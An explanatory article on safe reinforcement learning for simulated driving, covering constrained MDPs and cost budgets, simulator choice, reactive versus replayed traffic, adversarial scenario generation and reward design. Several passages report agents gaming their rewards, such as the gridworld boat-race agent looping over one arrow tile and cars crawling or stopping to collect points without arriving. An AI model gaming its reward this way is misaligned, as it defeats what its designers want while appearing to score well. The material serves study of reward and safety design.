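# Safe reinforcement learning in driving simulators: building training environments that teach safe driving

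## What a safe training environment for a simulated driver has to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers use it to teach cars to drive in simulators, where a crash wastes only computing time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep harm within a stated limit while it learns, after it has finished learning, or both. Whether the program does so depends partly on the learning algorithm and partly on the training environment, which includes the simulated roads and traffic and the rules that score each drive and determine when it ends.

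### The learning loop

The learning driver is called the agent. The simulator divides time into short steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers such as its speed, its position in the lane and the distances to nearby objects. It then acts by setting the steering and acceleration. The simulator advances the world by one step and returns two more numbers, a reward and a cost. From time to time, the learning algorithm uses the record of these steps to update the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that actions that scored well become more likely.

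The reward is the number the agent learns to maximise. In driving, it usually increases with progress along the route and includes a bonus for arriving. The cost is a separate number that records unsafe events. For tasks in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates its own roads, *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) sets the cost to 1 at any step in which the car collides or leaves the road, and to 0 otherwise.

An episode is one drive, from a start state to arrival, time-out or some other ending. A scenario is one road layout with its traffic, obstacles and start conditions, and an agent normally drives the same scenarios repeatedly. Careful experimenters reserve some scenarios, called held-out scenarios, for evaluation only.

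Suppose a car must travel 300 m along a two-lane road, and a broken-down vehicle blocks its lane at 150 m. The car's top speed is 20 m/s and the agent decides ten times a second, so at full speed the car covers 2 m between decisions, reaches the obstacle after 75 decisions and could finish the road in 150. The designers want the car to check the other lane, move across, pass with room to spare and reach the end of the road. It could instead hit the vehicle, swerve onto the verge to get round it, or stop behind it and wait for the time-out. Stopping incurs no cost, but the car never reaches the end of the road.

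Even this small task has a continuous domain, in which positions, speeds and steering angles can take any value within a range. Nobody can list the correct action for every possible situation, so the policy has to generalise from those it has encountered.

### Reward, cost and the budget

The usual way to combine the two numbers is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the loop above written as mathematics: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the chance of each next state from the current state and action, a reward function and a distribution of start states. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit:

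$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and T is the last step of the episode. The goal is to find the policy that maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at most d. "Expected" means averaged over everything left to chance, including the traffic and any randomness in the agent's own choices. A person picks d, the cost budget.

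Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the budget d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so a policy can be unsafe for 2.5% of an episode. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses the same budget and cost for a car-like robot, but its episodes last 500 steps, so the robot can be unsafe for 5% of each one. Readers therefore need the episode length to interpret a budget.

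The cost budget also limits only an average. At ten steps a second, a budget of 25 permits two and a half seconds of contact in every drive, or 25 seconds in one drive out of ten and none in the other nine. Constraint satisfaction means that the measured average cost is at or below the budget, so some episodes may still have been unsafe. A budget of zero would rule out unsafe drives in principle, but a hundred clean test drives can't establish that the expected cost is exactly zero. Ray and colleagues note that the framework also allows stricter limits on the probability that a drive's total cost passes some level, the average cost over the worst fraction of drives, or the expected cost in each separate state, but their experiments used the plain average.

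### From hidden scores to cost budgets

Researchers worried that an agent might score well while behaving badly before the CMDP benchmarks existed. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this problem measurable with a set of small worlds, none larger than ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which captures what the designers actually want, including safety.

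Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two functions differ. Their boat race is the clearest example for anyone who writes driving rewards. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise laps round a track, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The hidden score measures net progress round the track. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow earns as much reward as racing, and both learning algorithms that the team tried, A2C and Rainbow, learned to do that instead of sailing laps. A driving reward that gave points for each checkpoint, and deducted none for reversing back over it, would have the same flaw.

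When the two functions agree but the agent still does badly, the problem is robustness. In the lava world, the agent learns to cross a bridge between lava fields, and the experimenters then shift the bridge by one cell. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the shifted world and A2C averaged −78.5. In some runs, the agent headed straight into the lava.

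Leike and colleagues suggest that specification problems deserve priority, because an agent gains reward by becoming more robust but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument is persuasive for the boat race but less so for the lava world, where the bridge never shifted during training, so the agent gained no reward for coping with a shift. An agent has an incentive to handle only the variation it meets in training, and the designer of a driving simulator decides how much variation to include.

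Two years later, OpenAI extended this work from grids to continuous movement with *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot (a simple point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo") reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes among hazards. It focuses on safe exploration, the problem that an agent learning by trial and error will try dangerous things. These attempts are harmless in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected that some settings, especially those involving contact with humans, would be too hard to simulate, so training would have to move into the real world.

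"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposed constrained learning as the field's standard formalism. If a designer folds safety into the reward as a fixed penalty, they cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A fixed collision penalty can fail outright if the rewards for completing trips are large enough. Even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent safe during training. With a constraint, the designer chooses the outcome, such as an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the collision penalty, called the Lagrange multiplier, until the agent meets it.

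Critics answer that constraints merely move the difficulty, because somebody still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too, and conjectured that a list of "don'ts" would transfer between tasks better than a list of "dos". That seems right for driving, since a cost for hitting things carries over unchanged from the blocked lane to a junction, while a reward for reaching the 300 m mark does not. But any gap in the cost carries over too. *MetaDrive* (2021), the paper that introduced the simulator, calls for building safety constraints into the policy rather than shaping reward and cost by hand, and points to training with a human in the loop.

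### What "aligned" can mean for an environment

As a working definition, a training environment is aligned if its scenarios, reward, cost and episode-ending rules give the driving its designers want the highest expected reward among policies that stay within the cost budget. The term "aligned training environment" has no settled technical meaning, and several research groups use similar terms for different things.

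*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) defines an "ethical environment", the closest formal counterpart to a safe training environment. It starts with separate rewards for the agent's own goal and for ethical conduct, then adds them together with a weight on the ethical part. Its main theorem shows that a large enough weight makes every optimal policy ethical, provided that at least one ethical policy exists. The proof raises the weight until each unethical policy scores worse than an ethical one. This works because the theorem covers finite problems, which exclude driving on a continuous road. The theorem also assumes that the ethical reward correctly describes ethical conduct, and specifying such a reward is most of the difficulty in driving.

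Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, explains that the approach is appealing because it moves responsibility from whoever picks the learning algorithm to whoever designs the environment, and any agent that optimises the combined reward should be aligned. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the guarantee to several values. In their autonomous-vehicle example, the values are safety, achievement and comfort, and the learned driving depends on how the designer ranks them.

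Other usages are narrower. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures only the alignment of the reward function, by how well it agrees with people's preferences between sample behaviours. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe environment" for an environment with a built-in filter for unsafe actions, whether or not its reward is any good.

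An experiment in MetaDrive shows that an environment can meet a definition based on the best-scoring policy and still train a car that never reaches its goal. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) first trained a car on a fixed track with an algorithm that always ranks safety above the task. It reached the goal in 98.7% of test episodes, at about 21 km/h. From that run they took a weight of about 5.7 for the safety reward, added the weighted reward to the task reward, and trained a new agent on the sum. The new car never crashed, but it drove at only 7.5 km/h (5.8 in another passage of the paper) and ran out of time in every episode.

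At 10 km/h, the car lost 0.35 points a step for slowness but could more than make up for it by keeping neatly to the right-hand lane, which earned up to 0.625. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues attributed the crawling to a local optimum, a policy that scores better than similar policies but is not the best available. If they are right, the environment may well satisfy the definition and still have taught the wrong driving, because the definition covers only the best-scoring policy, which a learner may not find. They still counted the environment as safe, based on the share of runs without a crash.

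### Four places where an environment can go wrong

The environment has to vary its scenarios between episodes. If a broken-down vehicle is always at the 150 m mark, a policy can score perfectly by changing lanes at 120 m, whether or not anything is there. Safety Gym rearranges its layout at the start of every episode to stop agents from memorising a path.

**Reward.** Designers like to reward useful intermediate steps, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that confusing a means with the end, even slightly, can produce severe misalignment. The danger is greatest when the agent can't visit high-reward states often but can linger in states that are valuable mainly for what they lead to. The blocked lane fits this description because the car arrives only once per drive but can stay in the free lane until the drive ends. Suppose arrival earns 10 points, each step in the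 free lane earns 0.1 as encouragement, and the drive times out after 60 seconds, or 600 steps. A car that parks in the free lane can then earn up to 60 points.

A cost that records only collisions misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in one. Cook, a critic quoted in VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools*, points out that a car told to avoid collisions could still drive two centimetres from other cars all day. Under the collision-or-off-road rule, passing the broken-down vehicle at 20 m/s with that clearance has a cost of zero.

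If the designers end each drive at the first collision or departure from the road, but keep the cost of 1 and the usual budget of 25, no drive can cost more than 1. Every policy then satisfies the constraint, including one that rams a broken-down vehicle on every drive.

### Three questions about the result

*Was training safe?* Training-time safety concerns how much harm, or simulated harm, occurred while the agent was still learning. An agent can cause a lot of harm during training and still end up with a good policy. In another of the gridworlds, a robot that water would destroy has to cross an island, and it receives a running measure of its distance from the water. With both of the algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried, the robot learned the route only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm had a way to use the distance measurement.

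A policy satisfies its constraint when its average cost stays within the budget. This result depends on the cost function, the budget and the drives included in the average. If any of these is badly chosen, meeting the budget means little.

Evaluation-time safety is how safely the finished policy drives with learning switched off and any training aids set up as they will be in use. The aids matter because they can prevent collisions that the agent would otherwise have caused. A shield checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe, while a guardian, human or automated, takes over in danger. If a guardian steered the car around an obstacle on every training drive, the log would show no collisions even if the agent had never learned to change lanes.

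Scenarios matter as much as aids. The safety benchmark built on MetaDrive can generate separate maps for training and testing, and *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) lists this as one of the benchmark's main uses. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the training and evaluation scenarios overlapped, so the paper limits its MetaDrive conclusions to driving conditions like those in training. In the blocked-lane example, testing the car only on the 150 m breakdown it trained on would not show how it handles a vehicle stopped at 100 m.

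## Choosing the simulator and the traffic the agent learns in

An agent learns only from the roads, traffic and mistakes that its simulator can produce, so the choice of simulator limits what the agent can learn from any reward or cost. Designers weigh realistic images and physics against simulation speed, and invented roads against recorded ones. They also decide how the other cars behave, which can change the same agent's crash rate almost fourfold.

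### What each kind of simulator leaves out

The simplest simulators calculate a car's movement with a formula. In the bicycle model, a car has one front wheel and one rear wheel, and its next position depends on its speed, acceleration and steering angle. The lightweight open-source simulator highway-env uses this model. A car in this model can't skid, even if it swerves round the broken-down vehicle at 20 m/s. *MetaDrive* groups highway-env with simulators that either reduce driving to high-level choices or offer only simple scenarios. If an agent only picks "change lane" and a built-in controller turns the wheel, the agent never learns to steer past an obstacle.

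MetaDrive simulates the chassis and wheels with a physics engine, and the agent controls steering, braking and acceleration directly. The simulator can generate an unlimited number of new roads and place cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles along them. In the standard set-up, the agent receives 240 distance readings from a simulated laser scanner with a range of 50 m, so at 20 m/s it detects a stopped car at most 2.5 seconds before reaching it. The graphics are crude, and the generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

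CARLA is a better fit when the agent must drive from camera images. It renders 3D towns with changing weather and daylight, simulates cameras, lidar (laser range-finding) and radar, and models wheel friction and suspension. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA. Its weakness for training is a lack of variety. *MetaDrive* points out that simulators with hand-made maps offer too few scenarios, and that an agent trained in one town often fails in another.

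Other simulators, such as Waymax and nuPlan, start from recordings of real streets, each with its own dataset. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds more than 100,000 nine-second clips of city traffic. They consider behaviour the harder problem in driving policy, so Waymax simulates no sensors and gives the agent the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects directly. At 20 m/s a car covers only 180 m in a nine-second clip, so the blocked-lane drive would end 120 m before its destination.

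Recordings contain errors too. Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024) found in *GPUDrive* that about 2% of the goals in the Waymo data are unreachable because of labelling errors, such as a car-park exit marked as an impassable road edge. When Fu and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own routes in Waymax, the simulator flagged a collision in 0.61% of clips and a departure from the road in 0.32%, which they attributed to noise in the data, so an agent that copied the humans exactly would still incur some cost.

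### How fast they run

Reported simulator speeds differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but some count scene-steps and others count agent-steps. A scene-step advances the whole scene and an agent-step advances one car, so one step of a scene with 40 learning cars counts as 40 agent-steps. *DriveMLP* (2026) gives timings for nuPlan, *SceneFactory* (2026) for MetaDrive, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) for PufferDrive, a fast simulator that shows Waymo clips from above in two dimensions.

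| Simulator and set-up | Reported speed per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, unoptimised | about 3 scene-steps | *DriveMLP* |
| nuPlan, optimised | about 630 scene-steps | *DriveMLP* |
| MetaDrive, one agent among 10 rule-based cars | 300 scene-steps | *MetaDrive* |
| MetaDrive, 40 agents | 1,050 agent-steps | *SceneFactory* |
| Waymax, 16 scenes at once on a GPU | over 5,000 scene-steps | Fu and colleagues |
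| GPUDrive, during training | 200,000–500,000 agent-steps | Kazemkhani and colleagues |
| PufferDrive 2.0, on one GPU | 390,000 steps | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |

GPUDrive also has a headline figure of 2.3 million agent-steps a second, but that counts every road user, including parked cars.

Much of the slowness comes from software overhead rather than from simulating cars. The nuPlan speed-up in *DriveMLP* came with converting the scenarios beforehand and storing the maps, so the program no longer rebuilt them as it ran. *SceneFactory* traced MetaDrive's limit to Python code that handles agents one at a time, not to the physics.

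Speed matters most for very long training runs. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive for two billion steps on 80,000 Waymo clips. At PufferDrive's 390,000 steps a second, the simulation alone takes about an hour and a half, whereas a single copy of MetaDrive at 300 steps a second would need 77 days. But MetaDrive's safe-driving benchmark trained each agent for only 500,000 steps, which is less than half an hour of simulation. MetaDrive is probably fast enough for a first study of cost budgets.

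The fast simulators also have gaps. GPUDrive did not properly represent lanes when it was released, which made it hard to reward a car for staying in one. PufferDrive's default steering options were all sharp turns, and the agents in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) struggled to stay aligned with the road until the researchers added gentler angles. Rewarding smooth driving doesn't help if the agent has no smooth actions to choose from. *Pictura* (2026) fills other gaps in PufferDrive by adding a view from each agent's own position, along with pedestrians and cyclists that a policy can control.

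### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

Cars in replayed traffic follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, while cars in reactive traffic respond to it. The most common rule for reactive cars is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from the distance to the vehicle in front and the difference in their speeds.

Suppose a car is approaching in the free lane as the agent reaches the broken-down vehicle. If that car replays a recorded drive, it will hit an agent that pulls out, even with ample room to brake. The agent may learn that other cars never give way and that it should wait behind the obstacle until the road is empty. It may also learn to match the recorded driver's timing, since a replayed car behind it will run into it if it slows down more than that driver did. If the approaching car uses IDM, it brakes, and the agent may learn to pull out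 without checking for traffic.

Fu and colleagues measured both effects by training agents in Waymax with a reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road. When tested in replayed traffic, agents that had learned there crashed in 8.67% of clips, while agents that had learned among IDM cars crashed in 25.15%. The agents that had learned in replayed traffic also did slightly better when tested among IDM cars, crashing in 4.91% of clips compared with 6.50%.

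Fu and colleagues think the IDM cars were too easy to exploit because they stop for the agent, which gives it little reason to avoid collisions itself. Agents that learned in replayed traffic crashed about a third as often on the same test, so the test alone doesn't explain the 25.15%, although replayed cars do inflate it by causing collisions that real drivers would prevent. The IDM cars seem to have acted as an undeclared guardian, preventing collisions for the agent. With their help, an agent could meet a cost budget and then exceed it as soon as other drivers stopped making room.

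IDM cars also react to the agent in limited ways. In Waymax, they follow their recorded path and adjust only their speed, so they can't steer around a stopped agent. MetaDrive lets researchers replace its replay traffic with IDM traffic on the same recorded map, which makes it easy to test a policy in both kinds of traffic.

A third option is to learn the traffic's behaviour from data. In *TorchDriveEnv*, Lavington, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used one learned model to place cars realistically at the start of each episode and another to drive them. One validation scenario is close to the blocked lane, with a parked vehicle that the agent has to drive around. Agents trained on empty roads did not cope once other cars appeared, while agents trained in traffic did reasonably well with or without it. Even agents trained with the best standard algorithms kept colliding and leaving the road at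 rates that Lavington and colleagues considered significant, no matter how high their reward rose.

Kazemkhani and colleagues instead supply traffic trained by reinforcement learning. Their cars reach 95% of their goals on 1,000 training scenes but are extremely aggressive, so the team suggests using them to test how an agent handles unfamiliar behaviour. Designers can also mix reactive and replayed traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) ran 2,048 simulated worlds on each of 96 GPUs, half with each type. An agent trained in that mixture can't count on other cars to brake, though some do.

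### How MetaDrive builds a map

MetaDrive assembles roads from blocks. Each block has one or more sockets, short stretches of road where another block can attach. To build a map of a given number of blocks, the generator works as follows:

1. It picks a block type at random from straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection. It also draws the details at random, such as the number of lanes, their width and the curvature.
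2. It picks a socket on the new block and a free end on the existing map, then rotates the block so that the two line up.
3. It checks whether the new block crosses any existing road. If it does, the generator discards the block and tries another, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. If nothing overlaps, the block joins the map and the generator moves on to the next one.
5. If every attempt fails, the generator removes the previous block and tries something else in its place.

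If the map so far is a straight road followed by a tight curve that bends back towards it, and no third block fits, the generator removes the curve, tries another block, perhaps a roundabout, and continues. The overlap check guarantees a usable road plan, but it also rules out flyovers.

MetaDrive then adds traffic in one of two ways. In respawn mode, cars appear at random points, and the simulator moves each one to a new starting point when it finishes. In trigger mode, cars start moving only when the agent enters a zone such as an intersection, which produces more encounters per drive. The generated maps use IDM traffic by default.

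### One map, many maps and recorded roads

The MetaDrive paper examined how much variety an agent needs by training agents on different numbers of generated maps and testing them on held-out ones. It used two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Agents trained on a single map did much worse on new maps than on their own. As the number of training maps increased, success on new maps rose, crashes and departures from the road fell sharply, and the gap between training and test performance closed.

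Safety costs followed the same pattern. The team trained PPO on varying numbers of maps, once with a fixed penalty for cost and once with a Lagrange multiplier. With few maps, both versions had low costs in training and high costs on new maps. An agent that met its constraint in training may therefore still drive unsafely elsewhere, because it learned to stay safe only on particular roads. The multiplier can't correct this, since it responds only to costs that occur in training.

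The team then used recorded Waymo scenes, 1,000 for training and 100 separate ones for testing. Agents trained on more scenes again did better in testing. With more than about 100 training scenes, agents did slightly better in testing than in training, probably because people had hand-picked the test scenes while the training set still contained noisy and invalid ones.

However, when the team tested the PPO agents from the generated-map experiment on the 100 recorded Waymo scenes, those trained on more generated maps did no better. The team also varied the mix of generated and recorded scenes across five training sets of 100 scenes each, with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% coming from Waymo. SAC agents trained on a larger share of recorded scenes succeeded more often on the Waymo test, even though they succeeded less often in training because the recorded scenes were harder.

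*MetaDrive* concludes that training data must resemble the data an agent will face, and that the wrong kind of variety can't compensate for a mismatch. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the roads and the traffic. Traffic was reactive on the generated maps and replayed in the Waymo scenes. Fu and colleagues later showed that this change in traffic alone can multiply an agent's crash rate, so some of the failure may come from the traffic rather than the roads. Rerunning the Waymo test with reactive IDM cars would help separate the two effects.

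### Producing dangerous traffic on purpose

Another limitation of recorded traffic is that accidents are rare. An agent can drive thousands of clips without meeting a car that cuts in at the last moment. Adversarial scenario generation addresses this by changing another car's path to endanger the agent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, made this fast enough to run throughout training. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training, and "closed-loop" means that the attacks change as the agent changes. The method takes a nine-second Waymo clip, keeps the first second and rewrites the other eight for one opposing car. A model that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths this car might plausibly take, each with a probability. CAT compares them with the agent's last five drives through the same scene and gives each path i a score:

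$$\text{score}(i) = P_i \sum_{j} Q_j\, \alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

Here P is the probability of the opponent's path, Q is the probability of the agent's drive j under the policy that produced it, and k is the time step at which the two cars would first touch. The sum covers only the drives in which they would touch. The factor α gives later collisions less weight because predictions become less certain further ahead. With α at 0.99, a collision after 10 steps has a weight of 0.90 and one after 80 steps has a weight of 0.45. CAT picks the path with the highest score, and the opponent follows it in the next episode.

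Multiplying by P keeps the attacks realistic. If the five drives are equally likely and their weights sum to 1, each has a weight of 0.2. Without the time factor, a path with probability 0.3 that hits one drive then scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while a wild swerve with probability 0.02 that hits all five scores 0.02.

These attacks caused a crash in 69% of scenes against an agent that had already trained on Waymo clips. An earlier method, STRIVE, managed 66%, but it needed about two and a half minutes per scene while CAT needed 3.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues then trained new agents in MetaDrive on 400 scenes, with four kinds of traffic, and tested them on 100 others:

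| Traffic in training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The hand-written attacks cut crashes nearly as much as CAT did, but the agents trained on them covered about ten percentage points less of the route. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. The crash rate alone would not reveal this problem, or a car that stops behind the broken-down vehicle and waits for the time-out.

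However, CAT's opponent still replays a path chosen before the episode begins. It doesn't brake or otherwise react to the agent, so some crashes in training may be impossible to avoid.

### Choosing dangers the agent can survive

An impossible scenario, where the agent crashes whatever it does, teaches it nothing useful. If a car in the next lane swerves into the agent from a metre away, braking, steering and accelerating all end in a collision and earn roughly the same penalty, so the learning algorithm can't improve the policy by comparing them. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such scenes also make the agent generally timid or cause training to collapse.

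Their method, AlignADV, builds on CAT. They define a scenario as solvable if at least one possible policy can get through it safely:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \phi') \ge \delta$$

J is the expected total reward of policy π in the altered scenario φ′, with later rewards counting for less, and δ is a minimum score. Nobody can try every policy, so Mei and colleagues test each scenario with a rule-based expert driver instead. A scenario passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then pair attacks on the same scene, one that the expert survived and one that it did not, and adjust the traffic model to make survivable attacks more likely. The share of solvable scenarios rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as dangerous, with the smallest time to collision still averaging 0.58 seconds.

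The expert knows exactly where every other car is about to go, so it can escape by braking before another car has begun to swerve. An agent that sees only the present cannot do this, which makes the test too lenient in some scenes. The test can also be too strict, since a better driver might manage a scene that defeats this expert.

AlignADV also selects which scenes the agent practises. It first records what the current policy does in 149 fixed test situations, which gives a "behavioural fingerprint" of the policy. A separate network then predicts the probability p that the agent will succeed in a scene from three inputs: the fingerprint, the policy's responses to 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scene, and estimates of how well those responses will turn out. The chance of selecting a scene is proportional to 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 20% comes up eight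 times as often as one at 90%. The method updates these predictions every 25,000 steps and generates new attacks more often as training goes on.

Without the solvability test, this rule would make the sampler keep choosing impossible scenes long after the agent had mastered everything else, because the agent's probability of success in them stays near zero.

Mei and colleagues trained agents in MetaDrive on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98 others. Agents given CAT-style training crashed in 15.95% of tests in ordinary traffic. Making the attacks solvable lowered the rate to 14.79%, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. A small effect is unsurprising because only about 4% of the original attacks were unsolvable. Adding the sampler, which matches scenes to the agent's current weaknesses, lowered the rate to 11.80%. Two simpler samplers, one based on fixed difficulty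 scores and the other on past results, gave rates of 14.70% and 14.85%. The full method also needed 40.6% fewer steps than CAT-style training to get below a 16% crash rate. These results support matching scenes to the agent's weaknesses more strongly than they support removing impossible scenes, at least when the generator produces few of them.

The best agent completed 79.3% of the route on average in ordinary traffic and still crashed in 31.37% of the adversarial scenes.

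## Writing the reward, the cost and the rules that end an episode

On the same road and in the same traffic, an agent can learn to pass a broken-down vehicle, wait behind it or drive into it. Which of these it learns depends heavily on the numbers the designer assigns to each outcome. Even if each number looks sensible on its own, together they can make a crash score exactly the same as a safe stop.

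### MetaDrive's reward on the blocked lane

For ordinary driving, *MetaDrive* gives the car a reward at each step of 1 point per metre of progress along its lane, plus 0.1 times its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. On the last step, the car receives only a terminal reward of +10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road.

The speed term does little to encourage faster driving. A car at half speed earns half as much per step but takes twice as many steps, so it collects about 13.5 points over the 300 m road whatever its speed. The term therefore adds 4.5% to the points for each metre. The incentive to drive faster comes from discounting, because MetaDrive's algorithms multiply a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. The calculations below ignore both the speed term and discounting.

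If the car stops at 145 m, just short of the broken-down vehicle, it earns 145 points. If it drives into the vehicle at 150 m, it earns 150 − 5, which is also 145. Passing the vehicle and arriving earns 310. Now let the fine for a crash be F, and let p be the probability that an attempt to pass ends in a crash at 150 m. Trying to pass scores better on average than stopping when

$$310(1-p) + (150-F)\,p > 145, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{165}{160+F}$$

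With MetaDrive's penalty of 5, the threshold on the right-hand side equals 1, so the car should try to pass unless a crash is certain. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 14%. To make the car stop whenever the risk exceeds 1%, the designer needs a penalty of 16,340.

The threshold also depends on where the obstacle is. With a penalty of 1,000, the reward favors passing a vehicle at 50 m at a crash risk of up to 21%, but passing one at 250 m only up to 6%, because less road remains beyond it. The same penalty therefore allows different levels of risk, even on a single road.

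### Checking a reward before training

Many published reward functions have the same problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 closely, writing to their authors for missing details. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which need only arithmetic. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning that it may have one.

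| Check | What the designer does | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hints mixed with outcomes | Separates rewards for results from rewards for a style of driving | 13 of 19 papers clearly rewarded a style, such as keeping to the lane centre |
| 2. Wrong ranking | Scores two drives that people would agree on | 7 of 9 reward functions scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| 3. Wrong tolerance of risk | Finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
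| 4. Loopholes | Takes a bad drive the agent has learned, edits out the bad part and compares scores | A racing agent kept to the track centre, away from the fastest line, because its reward favoured the centre |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Lists everything that matters about a drive and looks for gaps | Ignoring passengers can produce harsh acceleration |
| 6. Double counting | Looks for two terms that measure the same thing | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
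| 7. Trial and error | Asks whether the team tuned the reward until the agent behaved | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
| 8. Incomplete description | Writes down the reward, discounting, ending rules and step length | Only 1 of the 10 papers gave all four |

Designers may want to add hints because the agent is rewarded for arriving only once, at the end of a long drive, and learns little from that about which earlier actions helped. But a hint can penalise the right manoeuvre. One of the reward functions deducted points for changing lanes, which the car has to do to get round the broken-down vehicle. Knox and colleagues recommend keeping hints separate from the true reward and using methods that provably leave the best policies unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers that used hints discussed such a guarantee.

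MetaDrive's reward fails the second check because a parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway scores 145. Any crash penalty above 150 corrects the ranking, but the third check requires a far larger one. With a penalty of 16,340, a crash halfway scores −16,190 and a completed drive scores 310, so about 52 completed drives offset one crash. On a 300 m road, that is one crash roughly every 16 km. Raising that distance to 100,000 km would take a penalty of about 103 million.

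Some published collision penalties are tiny. According to Knox and colleagues, the reward that CARLA's developers released in 2017 gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre, though the crash also ended the drive. Even under the strictest reward function that Knox and colleagues compared, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

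Small crash penalties are useful because an untrained policy crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty can teach it never to start driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or with a low penalty that rises to its realistic value as the driving improves, but they did not test either idea.

A larger penalty can't fix a poor measure of progress. Suppose one taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both score the same on the proportion of the route covered, but most passengers would prefer the second. The car that stops at 145 m similarly earns almost half the available points without reaching its destination. Designers could compare such outcomes by converting them all into money. US transport officials valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues consider this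 approach promising, but someone would still have to put a price on a passenger's fear or a trip abandoned halfway.

### Deciding what counts as a cost

If the cost is separate from the reward, the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress would offset a crash, but they still have to decide what the cost should count.

One option is to count near misses as well as contact. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) detects near misses by projecting every road user one second ahead at constant speed and checking whether the agent's car would overlap with anything. It uses the result to reduce the reward, but a designer could use it as a cost instead. At 20 m/s, the check flags the car once it comes within 20 m of the broken-down vehicle while still heading for it. A car that swerves 15 m from the vehicle would then incur a cost on about three steps. The check would still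 miss a car that passes with two centimetres to spare, since the projected paths never overlap. Catching that also requires a minimum clearance, perhaps one that increases with speed so that it doesn't penalise cars queuing at a junction.

The designer must also choose between counting time steps and counting crashes. *MetaDrive* describes its cost in one passage as 1 for each time step in collision and in another as 1 for each crash. At ten steps per second, a car that scrapes along a barrier for three seconds incurs a cost of 30 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A violent impact that lasts half a second costs only 5 under the first rule, so counting steps measures how long contact lasts rather than how much harm it does. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied accounts for severity with a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed.

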